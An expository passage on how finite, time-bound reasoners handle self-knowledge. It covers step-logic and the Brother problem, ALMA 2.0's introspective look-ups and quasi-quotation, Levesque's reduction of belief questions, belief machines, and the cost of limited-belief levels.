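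The conflict occurs because the brother axiom is false in the third run. At step 2 the reasoner has a brother but did not believe so a moment earlier. Moore's ideal reasoner already believes everything that follows from its premises, so if B is missing from its beliefs, B does not follow from those premises. A finite reasoner may lack B only because it has not derived it yet. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis acknowledge that their axiom is a simplification, since people know of their brothers through repeated experience over long periods and not from a single moment.

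How long the reasoner stays wrong depends on how many inferences it needs. Suppose ten implications, used one after another, lead from its premises to B. The reasoner concludes ¬B at step 3 and derives B at step 11. It notes the contradiction at step 12 and gives up ¬B at step 13. It has held the false belief for ten steps, and nothing in its belief set contradicted that belief for the first eight.

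Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis note that Moore did not count the Brother problem as true default reasoning, and say they could equally well have used a default about birds typically flying. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, find defaults and autoepistemic statements already mixed in the work of Raymond Reiter, who developed an influential logic of defaults. Reiter translated each default into a different proposition and formalized that instead, and Moore later recognized such propositions as autoepistemic. In both cases, a step-by-step reasoner has to decide whether to draw a conclusion before it knows everything that might count against it.

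The usual solution is a consistency test. A standard default rule has the form "if p, and it is consistent to believe q, then conclude q", so the reasoner must first establish that ¬q does not follow from its other beliefs. In the example with ten implications, the reasoner would find during this test that B follows, and would never conclude ¬B.

But the reasoner can finish the test early only if it finds a derivation of ¬q. If none exists, it has to rule out every possible derivation before it can conclude anything, and in first-order logic no general method can do this. Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis object that such tests depend on global properties of the reasoner's axioms and must be run before the reasoner reaches an ordinary commonsense conclusion, which takes time. They consider nearly all of a robot's real-world rules to be defaults, so the delay would affect almost everything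 it does. They prefer to let the reasoner jump to a conclusion and "then decide whether it was rash".

A consistency test also cannot use information the reasoner does not have yet. In one of their examples, a program concludes that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, and then learns that Tweety is an ostrich. A test run before it learned this would have found no inconsistency. Any reasoner in a changing world therefore needs a way to withdraw conclusions, whether or not it tests them first.

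Before the SL7 reasoner concludes ¬B, it checks only whether B was in its last belief set. This check takes little computation because the set is finite, as Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues note in *Active Logics*. Drapkin and Perlis had already written in 1986 that a finite belief set allows "a genuinely computational solution to introspection". The check doesn't cover what the reasoner could still derive, so it catches fewer errors than a consistency test, and the reasoner has to correct the others later.

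Their case for acting first and correcting later therefore depends on how well the reasoner can correct itself. For a reasoner like Dudley, with a train approaching, a quick conclusion that is usually right may be more useful than a certain one that comes too late. But he may act on a false conclusion before he has had time to withdraw it. SL7's method of correction is also unreliable. It removes the error in the third run, but when the reasoner has actually met its brother, it removes the true belief and keeps the false one.

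## Looking up one's beliefs only when needed

The SL7 reasoner records the absence of every sentence it has met and does not believe, although it will never use most of these records. In the Brother problem, only the records about B lead to a conclusion. A reasoner with a finite belief set can instead wait until a rule depends on whether it believes some sentence, then search its belief set for that sentence and store nothing about the search.

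In *Time-Situated Metacognitive Agency and Other Aspects of Commonsense Reasoning*, Goldberg (2022) extended active logic to handle self-knowledge and built the extension into a new automated reasoner, ALMA 2.0. Goldberg and Perlis describe this system and its use of look-ups.

### Rules that trigger a search

A rule in ALMA 2.0 can contain the condition pos_int('p') or neg_int('p'), for positive and negative introspection. To find out whether the condition holds, the system searches the current belief set for p:

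| Condition | If the search finds p | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| pos_int('p') | True | False |
| neg_int('p') | False | True |

(One remark in Goldberg and Perlis's paper gives neg_int the opposite values, but their definition and their examples require these.)

Dudley, for example, could have the rule "if neg_int('I have a plan'), keep thinking". When the search finds no plan, he adds the conclusion to his belief set, but not the condition. He therefore acts on his lack of a plan without holding any belief about it. A designer who wants him to have that belief can add a rule that derives Know('p') from pos_int('p'), or ¬Know('p') from neg_int('p').

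The rule for ¬Know can produce false beliefs because Know has no step number. The reasoner that starts with A, A → B and B → C finds nothing when it looks up C at step 2, so it adds ¬Know('C') to its belief set at step 3, when it also adds C.

Using the look-up directly also saves a step. With the rule "if neg_int('B'), then ¬B", the reasoner in the first run of the Brother problem would conclude at step 2 instead of step 3 that it has no brother. It would still make the same mistake as in the third run, because even without a stored record, the conclusion comes one step after the beliefs it depends on.

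A look-up also works for sentences the reasoner has never encountered, which SL7's rule excludes. A rule or question supplies the sentence, and the system only has to compare it with the finitely many it has stored. The reasoner can therefore get an answer about any of the infinitely many sentences it lacks, as long as it doesn't try to store all the answers.

Each search takes some computation, and negative look-ups have to be repeated. *Alma/Carne* (Purang, 2001) explains why in its description of an earlier implementation of active logic. To avoid redoing old inferences, that system applies a rule only when at least one of the sentences involved is new. But a negative look-up, neg_int('p'), can become true because the reasoner has lost a belief. Suppose the reasoner believes that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety does not fly, and then gives up the second belief. It has learned nothing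 new, yet the rule that birds fly in the absence of contrary information should now apply. Purang's system therefore checks all negative look-ups again at every step. With 50 of them and 1,000 stored sentences, this would take up to 50,000 comparisons per step. Purang found the method workable because the applications contained relatively few negative look-ups.

Alma/Carne also has a conditional, fif, that yields its conclusion only if all its conditions hold at the same step. In the Brother problem, the dangling time parameter arose because the reasoner used one condition and stored the rest for later, which fif does not allow. mclumd's *C-based Active Logic MAchine*, the Maryland group's published code for ALMA 2.0, keeps this conditional.

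### Variables inside quotation marks

A reasoner that looks up whether it believes a sentence has to mention the sentence without asserting it, so it needs quotation. *Quotation for Real-Time Metacognition*, by Goldberg, Josyula and Perlis, illustrates the difference between mentioning and asserting with a robot that has a rule to evacuate if an alarm is sounding. If the robot's microphone picks up the alarm, it believes "an alarm is sounding" and evacuates. If an unfamiliar source tells it that an alarm is sounding, it believes only "I heard 'an alarm is sounding'". The evacuation rule does not apply to the quoted sentence, so the robot can first decide whether to trust the source.

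Quoting sentences with variables is more difficult. "x is y's friend, for all x and y" and "u is v's friend, for all u and v" mean the same thing, so a look-up for one should find the other. But "u is u's friend, for all u" means that everyone is their own friend. ALMA 2.0 therefore lets a quoted variable match only another quoted variable, and requires the same pairing throughout the sentence. The first sentence doesn't match the third because x and y would both have to match u.

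This rule causes trouble for the statement "birds fly unless I believe that this one does not". A first attempt might be:

∀x ((Bird(x) ∧ neg_int('¬Flies(x)')) → Flies(x))

ALMA 2.0 treats the x in the quotation as a separate variable with its own "for all" inside the quotation marks. It therefore looks up "nothing flies", which has no connection with the bird in question. A reasoner that believes that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety does not fly still concludes that Tweety flies, because the quoted variable cannot match the name Tweety and the search finds nothing.

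Goldberg and Perlis solve this with a mark, typed as a backtick, that connects a quoted variable to the world outside the quotation:

∀x ((Bird(x) ∧ neg_int('¬Flies(ˋx)')) → Flies(x))

When x stands for Tweety, the system puts Tweety's name into the quotation and searches for "Tweety does not fly". It finds that sentence, so the rule does not apply. They call this device quasi-quotation, a term they take from the philosopher W. V. Quine but use slightly differently.

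If one quotation contains another, each mark takes the variable out of one pair of quotation marks, starting from the innermost. The number of marks can change the meaning. Consider "Bob believes that Carol believes that x flies":

| Marks on x | Meaning |
|---|---|
| None | Bob believes that Carol believes that everything flies |
| One | Bob believes that, for each thing, Carol believes that it flies |
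| Two | For each thing, Bob believes that Carol believes that it flies |

In the second case Bob has a general belief about Carol, and in the third he has a separate belief for each thing. A single mark that always moved the variable to the outermost level could not express the second case.

Goldberg and colleagues prefer quotation to modal operators such as Moore's L, mainly because theories with modal operators tend to assume logical omniscience and to describe the reasoner from a designer's point of view. Unrestricted quotation allows self-referential sentences, which can lead to paradoxes, but Goldberg and colleagues expect active logic to recover from these as it does from other contradictions.

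### What counts as a match

Suppose someone tells the reasoner that site 1 is on fire. The reasoner has a rule that it agrees with anything it has heard and also believes. It has stored "everything is on fire" but never "site 1 is on fire". Goldberg and Perlis think it should agree, and pos_int is true here because the general sentence matches the specific one when the variable stands for site 1.

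The look-up changes what counts as a belief. If only stored sentences count, the reasoner does not believe that site 1 is on fire. By the look-up's standard, it believes this about site 1 and every other site it has a name for. If the language has infinitely many names, one stored sentence can therefore give the reasoner infinitely many beliefs. The stored belief set stays finite because the system works out each of these beliefs only when a rule requires it.

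With look-up, the reasoner still has far fewer beliefs than it would if it were logically omniscient. Suppose it has stored "every site is on fire", in the form "if x is a site, x is on fire", together with "site 1 is a site". "Site 1 is on fire" follows from these two sentences but matches neither, so a look-up for it fails until the reasoner has drawn the conclusion. Whether the reasoner "believes" that site 1 is on fire can therefore depend on how its designer expressed the general belief.

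Matching can also work in the other direction. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues, a robot must paint a ball blue and be able to tell when it has finished. It can search for a sentence of the form "object x has color y", which finds the stored sentence "ball 256 is blue". The variables in this search mean "some object" and "some color", whereas in a stored sentence they mean "every". If a search for "x is on fire" finds only "site 1 is on fire", we can conclude that the reasoner believes something is on fire, but not that it believes everything is.

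So a designer has to choose which kinds of match suit a given question. ALMA 2.0 provides pos_int, neg_int and three variants of each, for a total of eight look-ups, some of which restrict the permitted matches.

### Does Steve have a shell?

Goldberg and Perlis test the look-ups on an example about mollusks, which they adapted from a 1981 problem by Scott Fahlman and colleagues. The reasoner believes that all mollusks have shells, that cephalopods are mollusks, and that cephalopods have no shells. These beliefs cause no conflict until the reasoner observes a cephalopod named Steve.

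One step after the observation, the reasoner concludes that Steve has no shell and that he is a mollusk. A step later, it concludes that he has a shell, because he is a mollusk. It then distrusts both sentences about the shell, meaning it keeps a record of them but stops using them in inferences.

The reasoner next uses a record of where its beliefs came from. "Steve has a shell" came from a rule about mollusks, and "Steve has no shell" came from his being a cephalopod, which is a narrower category. A general axiom tells it to treat such a case as an exception to the broader rule. It rewrites the mollusk rule as follows:

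If x is a mollusk, and neg_int('ˋx is abnormal for a mollusk in having no shell'), then x has a shell.

The same axiom adds a second rule, that any mollusk without a shell is abnormal in this respect. The idea of marking exceptions as abnormal comes from John McCarthy's work on circumscription, another approach to default reasoning. McCarthy's method takes considerable processing to minimize the number of abnormal things, whereas ALMA 2.0 only checks whether it currently believes that something is abnormal.

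Even with the rewritten rule, the reasoner has again derived by step 5 both that Steve has a shell and that he has none. This is probably because it can mark Steve as abnormal only if it believes he has no shell, and it has distrusted that sentence since the first contradiction. The look-up would then find no exception, and the mollusk rule would apply to him again. Further axioms end the conflict by restoring the conclusion from the narrower category. By step 8 the reasoner believes that Steve has no shell, and its beliefs stop changing soon afterward.

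Meanwhile, Goldberg and Perlis have the reasoner ask itself at each step whether it believes that Steve has a shell. It answers yes, no or unsure, and stores the answer with a reason:

| Step asked about | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | "Steve has a shell" is part of a contradiction, and the reasoner distrusts it |
| 5 | Yes | It acquired "Steve has a shell" at step 5 |
| 5 | No | It acquired "Steve has no shell" at step 5 |
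| 8 | No | It believes "Steve has no shell", and has distrusted "Steve has a shell" since step 6 |

The "no" for step 3 does not mean that the reasoner takes Steve to have no shell, since it distrusts that sentence too.

Only the "yes" answer for step 5 is correct, because "Steve has a shell" is in the reasoner's belief set at that step. The "no" answer depends on principle D of KD45, which says that someone who believes ¬p does not also believe p. This principle holds for a consistent reasoner, but this reasoner believes both at step 5.

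At step 6 the reasoner notices a conflict between its beliefs about the shell and distrusts both of its answers about step 5. The "yes" was true of step 5 and would have remained so, which means the reasoner also gives up some accurate self-knowledge when it corrects its error. A simple pos_int look-up at step 5 would have returned only the correct answer. The error came from the axioms that turn look-ups into answers.

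ALMA 2.0 has the look-ups pos_int_past and neg_int_past for questions about beliefs the reasoner no longer has. At step 8, pos_int('Steve has a shell') is false, but pos_int_past('Steve has a shell') is true, because the reasoner held that belief earlier. Goldberg and colleagues want a reasoner to be able to explain how it came to its present beliefs, including which contradictions it resolved.

Such questions require a record of earlier steps. The University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* places current inferences in a working memory and moves them into a history one step later. Because this history is separate from the current beliefs, it does not have to describe itself. It also does not have to repeat unchanged beliefs, and Purang's system records only the changes at each step. For the reasoner that starts with A, A → B and B → C, the history records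 those three beliefs at step 1, B at step 2 and C at step 3. Apart from the clock, these five entries are enough to reconstruct every belief set the reasoner ever has.

### Absent for now

Purang describes a negative look-up as an approximation. The system checks whether it has derived p so far, rather than whether p is unprovable.

The approximation can fail as it did in the third run of the Brother problem. Goldberg and Perlis encounter this in another example, based on a problem by Ernest Davis. The reasoner, Alma, tells Bob about a cake she plans to give Carol, who is standing nearby. Alma assumes that people who are not near a speaker do not hear what the speaker says. Her beliefs imply that Carol is near, but only as part of what she takes to be common knowledge, and she needs several steps to extract it. Before then, she concludes by default that Carol did not hear about the cake.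 One step later she derives that Carol did hear, and has to resolve the contradiction.

To test how well a reasoner can handle such conclusions, Purang collected 93 problems from the literature on default reasoning. The system applied a default whenever it found no stored reason against it, and withdrew the conclusion if a reason turned up later. It solved 46 problems as expected. Purang reported a success rate of 75 percent, but this includes 23 similar problems that Purang had not tried and was confident the system would solve. Without them, the rate is about half.

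There is less evidence on speed. Goldberg and Perlis report the steps at which ALMA 2.0 reaches its conclusions, but not how long a step takes or how that time changes as the belief set grows. The automated tests in mclumd's code compare the system's final beliefs with a list of expected ones, so they do not check the temporary answers at steps 3 and 5.

The code has a separate command that starts a backward search, in which the system tries to derive a given sentence. The search could find beliefs that a look-up misses, but deriving an answer can take much longer than finding a stored one.

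Goldberg and Perlis leave open when and why a reasoner should ask itself about a particular belief. In the mollusk example, they supply the question at every step. For look-ups inside rules, the designer decides by writing the rule. A reasoner that had to choose its own questions could ask too many and waste time on searches as useless as most of SL7's records. It could also ask too few. If Dudley derives a workable plan at step 30 but does not check for one until step 45, it is too late to start a 60-step rescue.

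## Deriving answers about one's beliefs from a finite store

Direct look-up can miss an answer that is only one inference away from the stored sentences. The main alternative is to give the reasoner a finite knowledge base and count it as believing whatever it can derive from that base when a question arises. A reasoner that has stored only A might then answer yes to "A or D" for every sentence D, so it would have infinitely many beliefs. It would not have to store its beliefs about its own beliefs either.

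### Belief as a disposition to answer

Many philosophers regard belief as a disposition. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, and likewise a person can believe something they have never thought about, as long as they would assert it or act on it in the right circumstances. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, observe that most people who can say whether Copenhagen is north of Rome will claim to have known the answer for a long time, even if they never considered the question. People who work out that 97 is prime say instead that they worked it out and now know it. Kaplan and Schubert therefore count as beliefs only what a person can see to be true without conscious effort.

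Some philosophers hold that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Critics have long objected that this would require infinitely many beliefs, one for each further "I know that", which a finite mind cannot hold. A defender who takes the dispositional view can reply that one habit is enough. Asked whether they believe a sentence, the person considers the sentence itself and says yes if they would assert it. If the question contains four layers of "I believe that", they apply the habit four times.

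This reply solves the storage problem, but it does not show that people have the disposition at every depth. Arthaud and Rinard mention research suggesting that humans reason only to a limited depth of nesting. Someone who loses track of a question after five layers is not disposed to answer it, even though a program can easily remove a hundred layers.

By the same habit, a person who would not assert a sentence answers that they do not believe it. The 1990 argument that a finite reasoner cannot know everything it does not believe depends on the assumption that the reasoner needs a separate stored belief for each sentence it does not believe. That assumption is false if a disposition to answer correctly also counts as belief.

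### Levesque's reduction

In 1984 Hector Levesque described a knowledge base by two operations, TELL, which gives it a sentence, and ASK, which puts a question to it. Questions can be about the world or about what the knowledge base itself knows. Let Lp again mean "I believe p". Levesque's representation theorem concerns a base whose sentences do not contain L. It reduces any question containing L to finitely many ordinary questions about what follows from the base. When the language has no "all" or "some", the procedure is:

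1. Find a part of the question of the form Lx, where x does not contain L.
2. Test whether x follows from the base.
3. Replace Lx with TRUE if it does and with FALSE if it does not.
4. Repeat until no L remains, and test whether the resulting sentence follows from the base.

Suppose that the base contains only "p or q":

| Question | Sentence to test | After replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
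| Do I know p? | p | p | No |
| Do I know that I do not know p? | ¬Lp | ¬FALSE | Yes |
| Do I know that I know "p or q"? | L(p ∨ q) | TRUE | Yes |
| Do I know that p or q is a truth I do not know? | (p ∧ ¬Lp) ∨ (q ∧ ¬Lq) | p ∨ q | Yes |

The first answer is no because "p or q" would also be true if p were false and q true. For the second question, the reasoner runs the same test, replaces Lp with FALSE, and gets ¬FALSE, which follows from any base. In the last case, the reasoner knows that there is some truth it doesn't believe, but not which one.

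The replacement is legitimate because Lp has the same truth value in every world that the base allows. The sentences that get the answer yes are exactly the ideal reasoner's beliefs, which form a stable set. By Levesque's theorem, an ideal reasoner thus has a finite store and a procedure for consulting it.

To answer a question containing "all" or "some", the reasoner may need to know which individuals it has beliefs about. Suppose that its base contains "Tom is a teacher" and "Sue or Ann is a teacher", and that different names refer to different people. Does the reasoner know that there is a teacher whom it does not know to be a teacher? It tests "x is a teacher" for Tom, Sue, Ann and one name that does not occur in the base. The last test covers everyone else, because nothing in the base distinguishes one unmentioned person from another. Only the test for Tom succeeds, so the reasoner can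 replace "I know that x is a teacher" with "x is Tom". It then checks whether the base implies that someone other than Tom is a teacher. The answer is yes, because Sue or Ann is a teacher.

Answering a question that doesn't contain "all" or "some" takes at most one test for each occurrence of L, plus a final one. Nesting adds little work, since "do I know that I know that I know p?" requires only one substantial test. But that test is a full deduction, and each additional atomic sentence doubles the number of cases it may have to cover. As in Moore's logic, "I do not know p" can be harder to establish than "I know p", because a first-order reasoner may search forever when p does not follow.

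### Telling the base about itself

A sentence that the reasoner learns may also contain L, which in Levesque's account refers to the base as it was before the reasoner learned the sentence. The brother axiom in its simplest form is ¬LB → ¬B, "if I do not know that I have a brother, then I have none". If the base contains only P → B, then B does not follow, so the reasoner replaces LB with FALSE and stores ¬B. If the base also contains P, then B follows, the axiom becomes trivially true, and the reasoner adds nothing.

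The second case corresponds to the third run of the Brother problem. Levesque's reasoner avoids the SL7 reasoner's mistake in that run, as a consistency test would, but it is no better at handling information that arrives later. If it learns P only after storing ¬B, its base becomes inconsistent and every sentence follows.

The sentence ¬Lp → p is also harmless if L refers to the earlier base, though in Moore's logic a premise of this form has no stable expansion. A reasoner that does not know p when it learns the sentence derives p and stores it. It then knows p, which is consistent with not having known p before.

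### What a base implies about itself

Levesque's procedure lets the reasoner test its own base, which is different from deducing something from the sentences in it. The logic in Emiliano Lorini's *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) makes this difference clear. Explicit beliefs are stored sentences, and implicit beliefs are those that follow from them, given what everyone takes for granted. Lorini builds possible worlds out of belief bases instead of assuming them from the start. Each world specifies some facts about the environment and what every agent has stored. The worlds an agent considers possible are those in which all of its own stored sentences are true.

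A slightly adapted version of his example has two agents, Ann and Bob. Ann has stored "it is raining" and "Bob explicitly believes that it is raining". Bob has stored only "it is raining". Both take for granted that the street is wet if it is raining. Neither has stored "the street is wet", but both implicitly believe it, and Ann implicitly believes that Bob implicitly believes it.

Ann's stored sentences must be true in all her alternatives, but her belief base there can differ from her actual one. In one alternative, it is raining, Bob has stored that it is raining, and Ann has stored nothing. So although "it is raining" is in Ann's actual base, she does not even implicitly believe that she explicitly believes it.

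Ann also lacks implicit beliefs about what is missing from her base, because it contains the missing sentences in some of her alternatives. Possible worlds provide full introspection in KD45 only because of the conditions on accessibility. Lorini's definition of an alternative does not impose these conditions.

Lorini shows that deciding whether a statement in this logic can be true is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. This result describes the difficulty of reasoning about the agents from outside. Ann can still check whether a sentence is in her own base by searching the base.

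### Introspection as a question to oneself

Kurt Konolige's theory of introspection gives the reasoner this additional ability. It builds on his deduction model, in which, as Moore and colleagues explain, a reasoner can derive some, but not necessarily all, consequences of its initial beliefs. In *A Computational Theory of Belief Introspection*, Konolige (1985) studied a robot's knowledge of its own beliefs. He wanted both to describe introspective behavior and to provide an effective way of building it into robots. To find out whether it believes p, such a robot queries its own belief system about p and uses the reply.

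According to Kaplan and Schubert, the deduction model cannot represent all the results of such queries. Its inference rules draw conclusions from sentences that are present, so the absence of a sentence cannot be a premise. No set of these rules could lead a reasoner from not believing p to believing that it does not believe p. Kaplan and Schubert therefore consider it misleading that Konolige uses the principle of negative introspection to describe some of his self-querying machines.

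In their own model, a self-query is part of the computation. Each agent has a belief machine, which can be any program that accepts new sentences and answers every query yes or no in finite time. They borrow the names TELL and ASK for these two operations. A self-querying machine needs a special word for itself, such as "me", because it only manipulates symbols and cannot tell whether "Bob" or "the man in the corner" refers to it.

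One of their sample machines has infinitely many beliefs but does little computation. It stores clauses, which are atomic sentences and negated atomic sentences joined by "or", and answers yes to any clause that contains a stored clause. After learning A, it therefore answers yes to "A or D" for every D. If it has learned A and A → B, however, it stores the second as "not A or B" and answers no to B, because B contains neither stored clause. It would even add ¬B without detecting a conflict. The SL7 reasoner has only finitely many beliefs at each step, but it would derive B from the same two sentences and detect the contradiction with ¬B.

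### Simulating someone else's beliefs

Kaplan and Schubert mainly asked when one reasoner can discover another's beliefs by running its own belief machine. Suppose Ann knows that Bob believes A and A → B, and that his machine works like hers. She gives a fresh copy of her machine the same two sentences and queries it about B. If it returns yes, she concludes that Bob believes B. This method is reliable under three conditions, two of which are relevant here.

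The finite basis condition requires that the machine be able to get from its initial state to every belief set it can have, given only finitely many new sentences and without losing any belief on the way. The beliefs it has at the start are therefore permanent. Useful negative introspection violates this condition. Before it has learned anything, an introspective machine says yes to "I do not believe that the shop is open", but it must say no after it learns that the shop is open.

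Simulation can then give a false result. Ann knows that Bob believes it is raining, so she tells a fresh machine that it is raining and asks whether it believes the shop is open. It answers no, and Ann concludes that Bob believes he does not believe the shop is open. But Bob may also have learned that the shop is open. To simulate his beliefs about what he does not believe, Ann would have to know everything he has learned. Positive introspection does not cause this problem, and Kaplan and Schubert describe a simple machine that has it and meets all their conditions.

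The closure condition is that a machine must not gain new beliefs when someone tells it something it already believes. Consider a reasoner that applies modus ponens only once per question. Given A, A → B and B → C, it answers yes to B and no to C. If someone then tells it B, which it already believed, it also answers yes to C, so it fails the condition. Kaplan and Schubert allow a reasoner to work out further conclusions outside its belief machine and then enter them as new information. They call this reflection and say it changes the reasoner's beliefs.

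Their distinction explains why each of the two reasoners in Drapkin and Perlis is wrong to assume that the other has already derived a conclusion. The assumption is correct if the belief machine reaches the conclusion automatically, but not if the conclusion requires reflection. Kaplan and Schubert mention a more cautious method by Andrew Haas, which also requires knowing that the other reasoner has begun to consider the question but does not need the closure condition.

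### Belief levels

A belief machine must answer in finite time, but that time could be a year. A more recent approach also limits the effort by dividing beliefs into numbered levels. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) studies a version without "all" and "some". The base again consists of clauses. At level 0, the reasoner believes what it can reach by unit propagation, a very simple kind of inference. If it has "p or q" and learns that p is false, it removes p from the clause, leaving q. It repeats this until nothing changes, and also accepts any clause that contains a clause it has reached.

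Each further level allows one more case split. The reasoner chooses an atomic sentence and supposes it true, then false. If it reaches a conclusion at level 0 under both suppositions, it believes that conclusion at level 1. If a supposition leads to a contradiction, the reasoner can ignore that case.

Suppose that the base contains "p or q", p → r and q → r. For example, it rained or the sprinkler ran, and either would have made the street wet. As clauses, the last two sentences are "not p or r" and "not q or r". None of the three clauses is a single atomic sentence or its negation, so unit propagation has nothing to start from, and the reasoner does not believe r at level 0. At level 1, it can split on p:

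| Supposition | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | "not p or r" leaves r | |
| p is false | "p or q" leaves q | "not q or r" leaves r |

It reaches r in both cases, so it believes r at level 1. The rules of SL7 would never derive r, because modus ponens requires p or q on its own.

Gerhard Lakemeyer and Levesque presented a logic of limited belief with introspection in 2013. Christoph Schwering showed in 2017 that questions about nested beliefs can again be reduced to questions without nesting, and that the reduction takes a linear amount of computation. In the example, the reasoner can ask whether it believes at level 0 that it does not believe r at level 0. It looks for r at level 0, does not find it, and answers yes. The answer is correct even though the reasoner believes r at level 1. The level number works like the step number in K(i, 'p') in that it specifies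 which kind of belief the reasoner lacks.

With levels, "I do not believe r" is much easier to establish than in Levesque's original account, because the reasoner only has to complete a limited search, not show that r does not follow from the base. The answer is also weaker, since r may still follow.

### What a level costs

If n is the combined length of the base and the question, the known procedure for level k takes time proportional to at most 2ᵏ × nᵏ⁺³. For n = 100, this gives:

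| Level | Bound, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million |
| 1 | 200 million |
| 2 | 40 billion |

In this case, each additional level multiplies the bound by 200. For any fixed level, the time is polynomial in n, but the exponent rises with the level. Results by Chen and colleagues imply that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can keep the exponent constant.

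If the level is part of the question, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This is surprising because full propositional deduction, with no limit on effort, belongs to a class that most researchers believe to be easier. The reason is that a reasoner with few case splits must find the best way to use them. Take these four clauses, adapted from an example by Chen and colleagues:

- s or t or u
- s or not t or u
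- not s or v or u
- not s or not v or u

To reach u at level 2, the reasoner can split on s first, then on v if s is true or on t if s is false. Splitting on t and then on s would not work, because the reasoner would still need to split on v if s is true.

Once the level equals the number of atomic sentences, the reasoner believes everything that follows from its base, and it can use ordinary deduction instead. So the approach is useful mainly if low levels are enough. Schwering's experiments with Sudoku and Minesweeper suggest that they are, but both games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules.

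The four clauses also show that belief at a fixed level can violate Kaplan and Schubert's closure condition. A level-1 reasoner believes "s or u", which it reaches by splitting on t, but it does not believe u. If someone tells it "s or u", it can reach u with one split. It supposes that u is false, obtains s, and then derives v and "not v", so u must be true. An observer who knows that the reasoner believes the four clauses and "s or u", and simulates it at level 1, may therefore wrongly conclude that it believes u.

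### Does a limit on effort account for time?

The step-logicians objected that theories of limited reasoning still treat conclusions as instantaneous. This is a fair objection to Levesque's original account, in which the reasoner has the answer to a question from the start, even if deriving it requires a very long deduction. The objection applies partly to Kaplan and Schubert. They distinguish automatic inference from reflection, and cite the time people take to answer as evidence for the difference, but their logic does not represent time. They expected that the model could be extended to do so.

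Supporters of belief levels can reply that the level limits the effort behind each answer. Dudley could choose the highest level whose bound fits the time before the train arrives. Chen and colleagues contrast this with running a full deduction and stopping it after a set time. They want a limit that people can understand and explain, whereas a timeout makes the reasoner's beliefs depend on the speed of its computer.

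But a level does not correspond to a number of steps. With A, A → B and B → C in its base, a reasoner believes C at level 0, because unit propagation continues to the end of the chain. The same is true of a chain of ten thousand implications, which would take the SL7 reasoner ten thousand steps. The bound limits the total time for such a chain, but the theory does not describe what the reasoner has concluded halfway through, which a reasoner needs to know if it may have to act before it has finished.

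Time also passes while the reasoner answers a question about itself. Suppose Dudley asks at step 30 whether his beliefs yield a plan at level 2, and the computation ends at step 36 with the answer no. If he noticed a rope at step 33, his beliefs may imply a plan by step 36. The answer is still correct for his base at step 30, so he has to remember which base it describes. In SL7 this delay is always one step, whereas here it depends on the question and the size of the base. Dudley could keep the answer current by accepting no new information until the computation ended, but then he would not learn about the rope.

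## What limited memory and time do to self-knowledge

Levesque's procedure computes answers about a reasoner's beliefs when a question arises, whereas the SL7 reasoner stores its self-knowledge. SL7's belief set is finite at every step, but a finite set can still be too large to use. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis also wanted the set to be small, and their program for SL0 had already bogged down in tautologies. In SL7, the rule of negative introspection can make the belief set grow just as uncontrollably.

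### How quickly the recorded absences grow

Taken literally, the rule also applies to its own results, because each record of an absence contains a new sentence that the reasoner does not believe. In the first run of the Brother problem, the reasoner makes three records at step 2. At step 3 it adds six more, three for the original sentences B, ¬B and P and three for the new sentences in the earlier records. It also concludes ¬B at step 3, so B and P are the only original sentences it still lacks. It now has nine records, each containing a sentence it does not believe, so at step 4 it adds 11 more, nine for those sentences and two for B and P.

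| Step | New records of absences | Total records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 20 |
| 5 | 22 | 42 |
| 6 | 44 | 86 |
| 11 | 1,408 | 2,814 |
| 20 | 720,896 | 1,441,790 |
| 30 | 738,197,504 | 1,476,395,006 |

From step 3 onward, a reasoner with N records adds N + 2 at the next step, one for the sentence inside each existing record and two for B and P. The total at step n is therefore 11 × 2ⁿ⁻³ − 2. These figures come from applying Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's rule as written. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis do not give them, and their published summaries omit the nested sentences.

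If each step takes a tenth of a second, the reasoner reaches step 30 in about three seconds. By then it has almost 1.5 billion records of absences, but its only useful conclusion is still the one it drew at step 3, that it has no brother. The records also slow its other reasoning. At step 11 it has 2,818 beliefs, and a program that tried modus ponens on every ordered pair of them would examine nearly 8 million pairs.

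Either of two small changes would stop the doubling. The reasoner could drop each record after one step, or it could record only the absence of sentences that do not contain K. The published summaries look as they would under the second change. Neither change affects the conclusion about the brother:

| Version of the rule | Records at step 11 | Records at step 30 |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 2,814 | 1,476,395,006 |
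| Drop each record after one step | 22 | 60 |
| Ignore sentences that contain K | 22 | 60 |
| Both changes | 2 | 2 |

So the explosion comes from both keeping old records and introspecting on them. A reasoner can notice what it does not believe without causing an explosion. But if it drops the old records, it can no longer say at step 30 what it did not believe at step 1.

In *Active Logics*, Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues acknowledge that recording introspective beliefs leads to "an overabundance of unnecessary introspective conclusions", so they were exploring versions with limited memory. The Maryland group had started with a limited-memory reasoner before it developed step-logic.

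### A reasoner with a small active memory

Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues describe this earlier program in *Memory, Reason, and Time*. They imagine a robot left to its own devices on a desert island, with a large database but only a few beliefs in use at any moment. Its memory has four main parts:

| Part | What it holds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Active memory | The sentences the reasoner is using now | A fixed number, usually eight |
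| Long-term store | Associations, such as "a bird calls up the rule that birds fly" | None stated |
| Chronological record | Everything that has left active memory, in order | None |
| List of recent facts | Sentences that were in active memory not long ago | Each expires after a set number of cycles |

In each cycle, the program applies modus ponens to the sentences in active memory, follows their associations in the long-term store, retrieves items from the chronological record and takes in observations. A temporary queue holds the results until all four processes have finished. The new sentences then enter active memory and push out the oldest ones.

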